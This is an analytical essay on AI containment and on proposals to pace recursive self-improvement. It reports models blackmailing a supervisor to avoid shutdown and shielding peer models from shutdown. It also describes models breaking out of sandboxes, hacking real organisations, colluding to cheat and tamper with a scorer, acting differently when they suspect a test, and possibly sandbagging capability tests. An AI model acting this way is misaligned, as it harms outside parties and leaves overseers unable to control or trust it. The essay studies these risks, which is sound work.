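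Other experiments fit this account less well. In a 2025 test that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. The model had no list of problems to finish, so self-preservation is a more natural explanation here. However, it learned of the shutdown and the supervisor's secret from the same invented emails, and it may have been continuing the story they suggested.

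Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, which the researchers call "peer preservation". Models did this more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither self-preservation nor confusion about instructions would directly explain the behaviour. A laboratory would need to know about this behaviour before asking one version of its assistant to help retire another.

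The explanation affects what the laboratory should do. If the assistant has misunderstood, better wording is enough. If it is too driven to finish tasks, it needs different training or tasks with clear stopping points. A real drive to survive would be more worrying, because it would persist between tasks.

Relying on wording is also risky if the assistant can edit its own instructions. It might shorten a long passage about shutdown to "please allow shutdown" to save processing time. Under two wordings that differed in roughly this way, Grok 4 resisted shutdown at rates of 2% and 72%.

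### Staying inside a sandbox

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, to test whether its models would stay inside when they could get out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The figure was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

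This is a large improvement in a model that is also better at finding security flaws, so a more capable model does not necessarily violate limits more often. The remaining risk still adds up to about a 79% chance of at least one crossing in 50 independent opportunities. The figure for ordinary work could be much lower, because Anthropic built the scenarios to make crossing possible.

Mythos 5 had also crossed boundaries outside Anthropic's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

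Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

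The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is low partly because most of the transcripts gave a model no opportunity to do anything similar. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed only 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. Even many of these may have involved no real opportunity. The scan therefore gives a good idea of how often severe incidents had happened, but not of how a model behaves when it has the chance to cause one.

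When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### When a model suspects a test

The improvement from 39% to 3.1% would be less reassuring if the newer model behaved better only because it thought it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

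Considering the possibility doesn't mean believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audit looked for something more specific, using tools that examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this score:

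| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness affected a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. That matters a great deal. Suppose one model crosses a boundary in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its score is 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 3.1%. In ordinary use it might suspect a test only 10% of the time, and it would then cross the boundary in 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 27% of runs. Another model might cross it in 3.1% of runs whatever it suspected. The two models would get the same test result.

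Researchers could tell them apart by comparing runs with and without suspicion. But if only four runs in every hundred are free of suspicion, the comparison requires a very large number of runs, and the suspicion-free runs may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the UK AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. Such a model might be more careful in ordinary use, where the people are plainly real, in which case its test results would overstate the danger.

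However, Järviniemi and colleagues found a problem with this more hopeful interpretation. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were especially pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

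Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight when the model recognises the test, so the drop in Mythos 5.2's sandbox score is open to interpretation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the recreated exercise because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Both may have contributed.

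The trend in the table is a problem for a laboratory that tests every new version of its assistant for a missing limit. The test could become less informative from one version to the next even if nobody changed it and no version tried to cheat.

Developers can instead monitor the system in use, and they commonly have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening too.

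### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings, and Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarised them under the same title.

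The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, each in its own sandbox. Over one week, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. Investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

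As in the shutdown experiment, the agents were mainly trying to succeed at their assigned task. Some even agreed to end their own runs early to gather information for the rest, which we would not expect from agents driven by self-preservation. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate to the scorer.

Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The incident is consistent with the earlier concern that training on long tasks rewards systems for finding a way past every obstacle, but the investigators did not establish what in the model's training made it so persistent.

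Although the agents had a task, they were not passive. They contacted one another and attacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do. Each sandbox was supposed to limit a single agent, but the group accomplished things that no member was meant to attempt. A laboratory that runs many copies of its research assistant would have to limit what the copies can do together.

People were also slow to notice what the agents were doing, and an off switch is of little use until someone knows there is a reason to press it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. In a conference presentation that Greenblatt cites, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

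The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved and reasoned, but not of whether ordinary security measures would have stopped them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

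### Do trained limits carry over?

Better training would reduce the need for containment if what a model learns in training also guides its behaviour in new situations. Thorstad expected models to learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, while the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong feature. The evidence from language models is mixed.

In the DReST experiments, language models learned to vary their shutdown time on the training questions. The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the models still often gave something up to influence shutdown.

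The experiment with the maths problems also gives reason for caution. Developers train models to follow instructions, but whether a model obeyed this one depended on how forcefully it was worded and where it appeared in the prompt.

An assistant trained on hundreds of shutdown requests could score very well on similar requests but be unprepared for an unfamiliar one if it learns only the pattern of its examples. Teaching it why the off switch matters might work better, but the laboratory would have to test this on kinds of request left out of the training.

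The UK AISI incident suggests that what a model says can differ from what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 could often recognise, when asked, that an action would harm real people, yet still take that action during the exercise. A questionnaire about limits could therefore be misleading about how an agent behaves when it is working. The same caution applies to the hypothetical questions in the DReST experiments.

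### From one model to the next

A limit that works in unfamiliar situations may still not carry over to a successor. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of research on how such systems change, explains that further training can make a model more capable while altering its existing safety properties. Those changes may be spread across the model's parameters and affect behaviour that the training did not target. They can also pass to later models, for instance when one model generates training data for another. The survey recommends checking after each update whether the model is still safe, separately from whether it has become more capable.

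*SAHOO* (2026) presents a method for monitoring repeated self-improvement that measures how far each version has drifted from the first. Suppose each round moves the research assistant two points further from its original behaviour, and staff have set an alarm at five. The alarm would sound after three rounds, when the assistant is six points from the first version, but it would never sound if each version were compared only with the previous one. The model in *SAHOO* improves through prompts built from feedback on its earlier answers, which is a much smaller change than training a new model.

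*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) puts five models in scenarios where they can configure a successor. It examines whether they would train the successor as a continuation of themselves, as a separate system subordinate to them, or as one that follows the human operator. It also examines whether they shape the successor's idea of what it is. These choices affect who would control the successor, but a model could give the operator control and still leave out a particular limit, such as the rule about approval.

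UK AISI has been developing tests of whether models sabotage safety research when they work inside an AI company. It has applied them to pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and to two earlier Claude models. The concern is that a model doing this research badly could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. Although these tests can reveal a model that undermines its successor's safety, they can't reveal a limit that disappears because everyone, including the model, was working on something else.

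No study from 2026 appears to have directly tested whether a model that trains a more capable one passes on its own limits. Even *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that has preserving constraints across updates as one of its main themes, poses this as an open research question. Researchers could test it by having a model that reliably asks for approval prepare the data and train a successor for speed, then counting how often the successor asks. They would also need a comparison group of successors trained by people given the same request, because people might forget the approval rule just as often.

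## Holding back recursive self-improvement by rule

Nobody has yet shown that a successor will keep its predecessor's limits, but a laboratory can decide how quickly it builds successors and what it lets them work on. A rule limiting either would restrain the laboratory more than the AI research assistant, so it could work even if the assistant cared only about speed. The difficulty is that people have to keep the rule even when they would gain from breaking it.

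### How much of the work AI does

Claude's share of the new code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

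Staff estimates are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Code output can also mislead. A reader of Thomas Kwa's post about the eightfold figure considers projects that need coding and other work in fixed proportions, where the other work used to take half the time. Even if coding then took no time, staff could finish at most twice as many projects and would need at most twice as much code. By the same reasoning, staff could produce eight times as much equally useful code only if other work used to take at most an eighth of the time. Otherwise, much of the extra code must be worth less than the old code.

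Claude does best when people have set the goal and the measure of success, as in the test where its average speedup of training code rose from about threefold to 52-fold. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

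People still mostly choose what to work on, though that may soon change. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It judged the best model's suggestion to be better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that a laboratory can't rely on Claude's poor judgement to keep people involved in these decisions. The results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked their mistakes.

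### How fast development is going

The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

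The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. On this reading, AI made development about 1.7 times as fast, which is far short of full recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

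The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

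Lorica also warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. This is a serious limitation, because those tasks can be scored automatically, which makes them the easiest to train on. Progress could be twice as fast on them and much slower on work that nobody can score, such as deciding which research is worth doing. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain and it may not continue at the same rate.

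### Where a rule could apply

A laboratory or a government could impose a limit at several points between one version of the research assistant and the next.

| Step | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Somebody chooses what to work on | A person must choose |
| The assistant writes code and runs experiments | A cap on the computing power for this research |
| The laboratory trains a successor | A delay before training, or a ban on training above some level of ability |
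| The laboratory tests the successor | Outside evaluators or a government can block its use |
| The successor takes over the research | A waiting period before it starts |
| Customers get the successor | A delay before release |

Delaying a successor's release does little to slow self-improvement, because the laboratory can already use it internally. A rule requiring a person to choose the goals or approve each change is easy to satisfy without much thought. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Under that pressure, staff could approve changes they hadn't read and still comply with the rule.

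A waiting period avoids this weakness because inattention can't shorten it. However, it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well.

### The proposed speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress because AI was playing a growing part in building AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

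*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from the end of November, outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from ordinary jobs that companies have used AI for for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a future model that could build its successor, which would build the next, "all without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

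To draw a line between these extremes, Amodei suggests a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. (Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.)

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The model can still do safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

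A law would have to define several of these terms more precisely. If a company releases ten small upgrades to its own researchers, it may be that no upgrade is "significantly" more capable than the last, even though the tenth is far more capable than the first. Comparing each version with the newest one that has completed its wait would close this loophole.

The purpose of the research can be just as unclear. Suppose the laboratory's new assistant spends its waiting period speeding up the code that trains a safety monitor. If the same code trains the next frontier model, the assistant has sped up its successor's training while doing permitted work. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to keep the improved code out of other projects until the waiting period ended.

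### What a fixed wait does

A 14-day wait would change little at first. If the laboratory takes 12 weeks to produce each new version, the wait lengthens the cycle by a sixth. If it later takes only two weeks, the wait doubles the cycle.

The wait matters most for a runaway process. Suppose the first version takes 12 weeks to build, the second takes six, the third takes three, and so on. Without a wait, the whole series takes less than 24 weeks, however many versions it contains. With a two-week wait after each version, ten versions take about 44 weeks, and each further version adds at least two more weeks. If each version depends on the one before it, a two-week wait allows at most about 26 versions a year, and a 60-day wait allows six.

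These figures overstate the delay because older models keep working while the new one waits. A simple equation includes their contribution:

rate of improvement at time *t* = *k* × *A*(*t* − *w*)

Here *A* is the ability of the laboratory's best model, *w* is the length of the wait, and *k* sets how fast a model of a given ability improves the technology. Research at time *t* uses the best model from time *t* − *w*. The table shows how long ability takes to double with a two-week wait.

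| Doubling time with no wait | If all research stops during the wait | If older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 14 weeks | 13.3 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

So the wait still matters more as development speeds up, but less than the first calculation suggests. A 60-day wait would lengthen the 12-week doubling time to about 17 weeks. The equation leaves out much that affects real research, including computing power and the ideas people contribute.

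A waiting period also doesn't limit how much more capable each version can be. If the laboratory can use new versions only six times a year, it has a reason to make each one as large an improvement as possible. Staff would have more time to inspect each version, but each one would differ more from anything they had inspected before.

### Is 14 days enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the pledge is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, in which case six 14-day waits would gain people 84 days. He calls this calculation optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that as many as six generations may remain. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon,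 when the driver needs to stop. After seeing the 14-day pledge, he wrote that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

More detailed estimates take into account that older models continue to work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Lifland, who works at the group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimates for a 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

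These results largely agree, but they come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent confirmation. Lifland also describes his figures as the middle of very wide ranges.

The wait looks short even by Amodei's standard. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. If the delay stayed about twice as long as the wait, as it was for a 60-day wait, a year's delay would need a wait of nearly six months. An agency could set one that long under Amodei's plan, but the wait Anthropic has pledged is much shorter.

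The best argument for the 14 days is that they give staff time to test a new model before it affects the next one. Lifland calls the pledge "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. Two weeks could be enough to find a missing approval rule, but is less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in rare situations or when the model doesn't detect signs of a test.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It says no incident prompted this and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The rest of Anthropic's research can continue during the six-week delay, so most of that time isn't lost.

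### Why not stop?

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland disagrees mainly with the last of these reasons. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

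Häggström goes further and says that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. This follows if stopping delays the outcome. If a less careful competitor takes the lead at the same speed, the company has given up its influence and gained little time. But a company can't use this argument against every step that would set it back without some evidence that its competitors would keep going.

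The two sides disagree more about whether AI can be built safely than about whether to stop if it can't, since Amodei also says he would stop in that case. Nobody knows how much time would be enough. If an agency can lengthen the waiting period, people can at least change their minds about how long it should be, which a fixed period of 14 days does not allow.

### Limiting computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company can use to make AI more capable. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research. A 15% cap would leave it less than a quarter of that amount, and it could use the other 85% of its computing power to serve customers or do safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year,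 though they think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over.

A cap on computing power for AI research would slow research immediately, whereas a required wait before deployment would have most of its effect later, when research is fast. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore suggests combining the two if politics allows. A cap on the *share* of computing power used for research has a weakness, because a company limited to 15% can double the computing power it uses for research by buying twice as many chips.

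Computing power also determines which models the rules cover. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would impose a cap and a waiting period from April 2027, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but warns that companies could do their AI research with models just below that threshold.

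Suppose a model needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain ability, so the rule covers it. If better methods halve the requirement every six months, a company can train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations a year later, and the rule no longer applies. The exempt model could also be better than the older, larger ones that the company is allowed to use during the wait. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for this and recommend removing or revising the exemption.

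METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a regulator who watched only the size of training runs could miss much of AI's effect on AI research.

A threshold based on ability would avoid this problem, and Amodei's plan includes one. It would block the training or use of models above certain levels unless safety and security had improved to match. But the threshold depends on measuring ability, and models score close to the maximum on the benchmarks Anthropic uses. A company or a model might also deliberately do worse on a test to stay below the limit.

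### Checking that companies comply

A waiting period restricts how a company uses a model internally, which is hard to see from outside. The computers that run a new model for customers could also run it for research. An older model that is still allowed to do research could send its hardest questions to the new model as if it were a customer. An auditor would need records of who used the new model and for what, and some protection against false entries.

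Under the full version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal on computing power, companies would log every job, along with the chips, model and person involved, and an independent auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures.

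Amodei thinks the key to verifying any slowdown is outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs the requirement with large fines. He expects evaluators without that authority to be either outmatched by the company's much better-paid staff or hoping for a job there.

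The METR assessment partly supports him. One member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

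But METR disclosed all of this, and its published conclusions were somewhat uncomfortable for Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI had made research less than twice as fast. The private version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR used one of the figures in it to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

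Evaluators without legal power can therefore find things that a company's public statements leave out, but they can't stop the company from redacting the evidence or cancelling a check. A waiting period that depends on evaluators' access needs a law that guarantees that access. Lifland and colleagues point out that under SB 27, independent checks of companies' reports on their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

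### Competitors

A company that waits may lose ground to one that doesn't. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. A 14-day wait would use up little of such a lead, but a 60-day wait could use up most of a three-month lead if only one company adopted it. This helps explain why Anthropic hasn't adopted the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone.

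OpenAI is the competitor that matters most for this. Karpf notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to the September essay, as did Elon Musk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also describes OpenAI as wanting to pace. But supporting pacing does not commit a company to waiting. Häggström writes that Amodei won't adopt the longer period without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that pacing is easy to favour because nobody agrees on what it means in practice.

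A national law could solve the problem between American companies, but not with China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because that lead rests on having about nine times China's computing power for AI rather than on a few months of research. The advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This argument is weaker the more advances Chinese companies make on their own.

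An international agreement would have to include several well-funded companies in several countries, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. According to Scientific American, Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside a data centre which AI model is running there or whether it is doing research.

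Smaller companies could also continue recursive self-improvement. SB 27 would let a large developer sell access to a new model during its waiting period, so a startup could immediately use that model for AI research. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the large developer. If they did, the rule would slow research inside one company but not across the industry.

### Who should decide

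Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the company's earlier proposal for a global mechanism was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Karpf thinks that Amodei believes what he writes but that his plans all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He expects the company to revise the plans if they get in its way, and he objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation.

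Anthropic has since delayed a training run, paused the general release of new frontier models, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. These steps are evidence against the claim that it wants to go at full speed, but they don't resolve Karpf's criticism, because Anthropic chose them, calls them experiments, and can end them. Amodei, quoted by Gould and Bostock, describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The rod in Fermi's reactor worked until people pulled it out, and Anthropic could likewise end the waiting period under pressure from investors or competitors.

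A law would take part of the decision away from the company. In the second essay, Amodei asks for one that would let the government block even internal use of a model. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. Someone who wanted only weak regulation would be unlikely to ask for these things, although a company that helps write a law can still influence its details.

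Governments have agreed to much less than this. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated outside evaluators across the industry, and that the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Evaluators could help enforce a limit on self-improvement, and a hotline could help after an incident, but neither sets a limit. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a limit.

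SB 27 would set a limit if it passed, but the bill does not yet specify the length of the waiting period or the percentage for the cap. Lifland and colleagues also worry that it would come too late. One of them gives a median estimate that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the rules would take effect. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but a waiting period is most useful when AI research is already fast, so it has to be in place before then.
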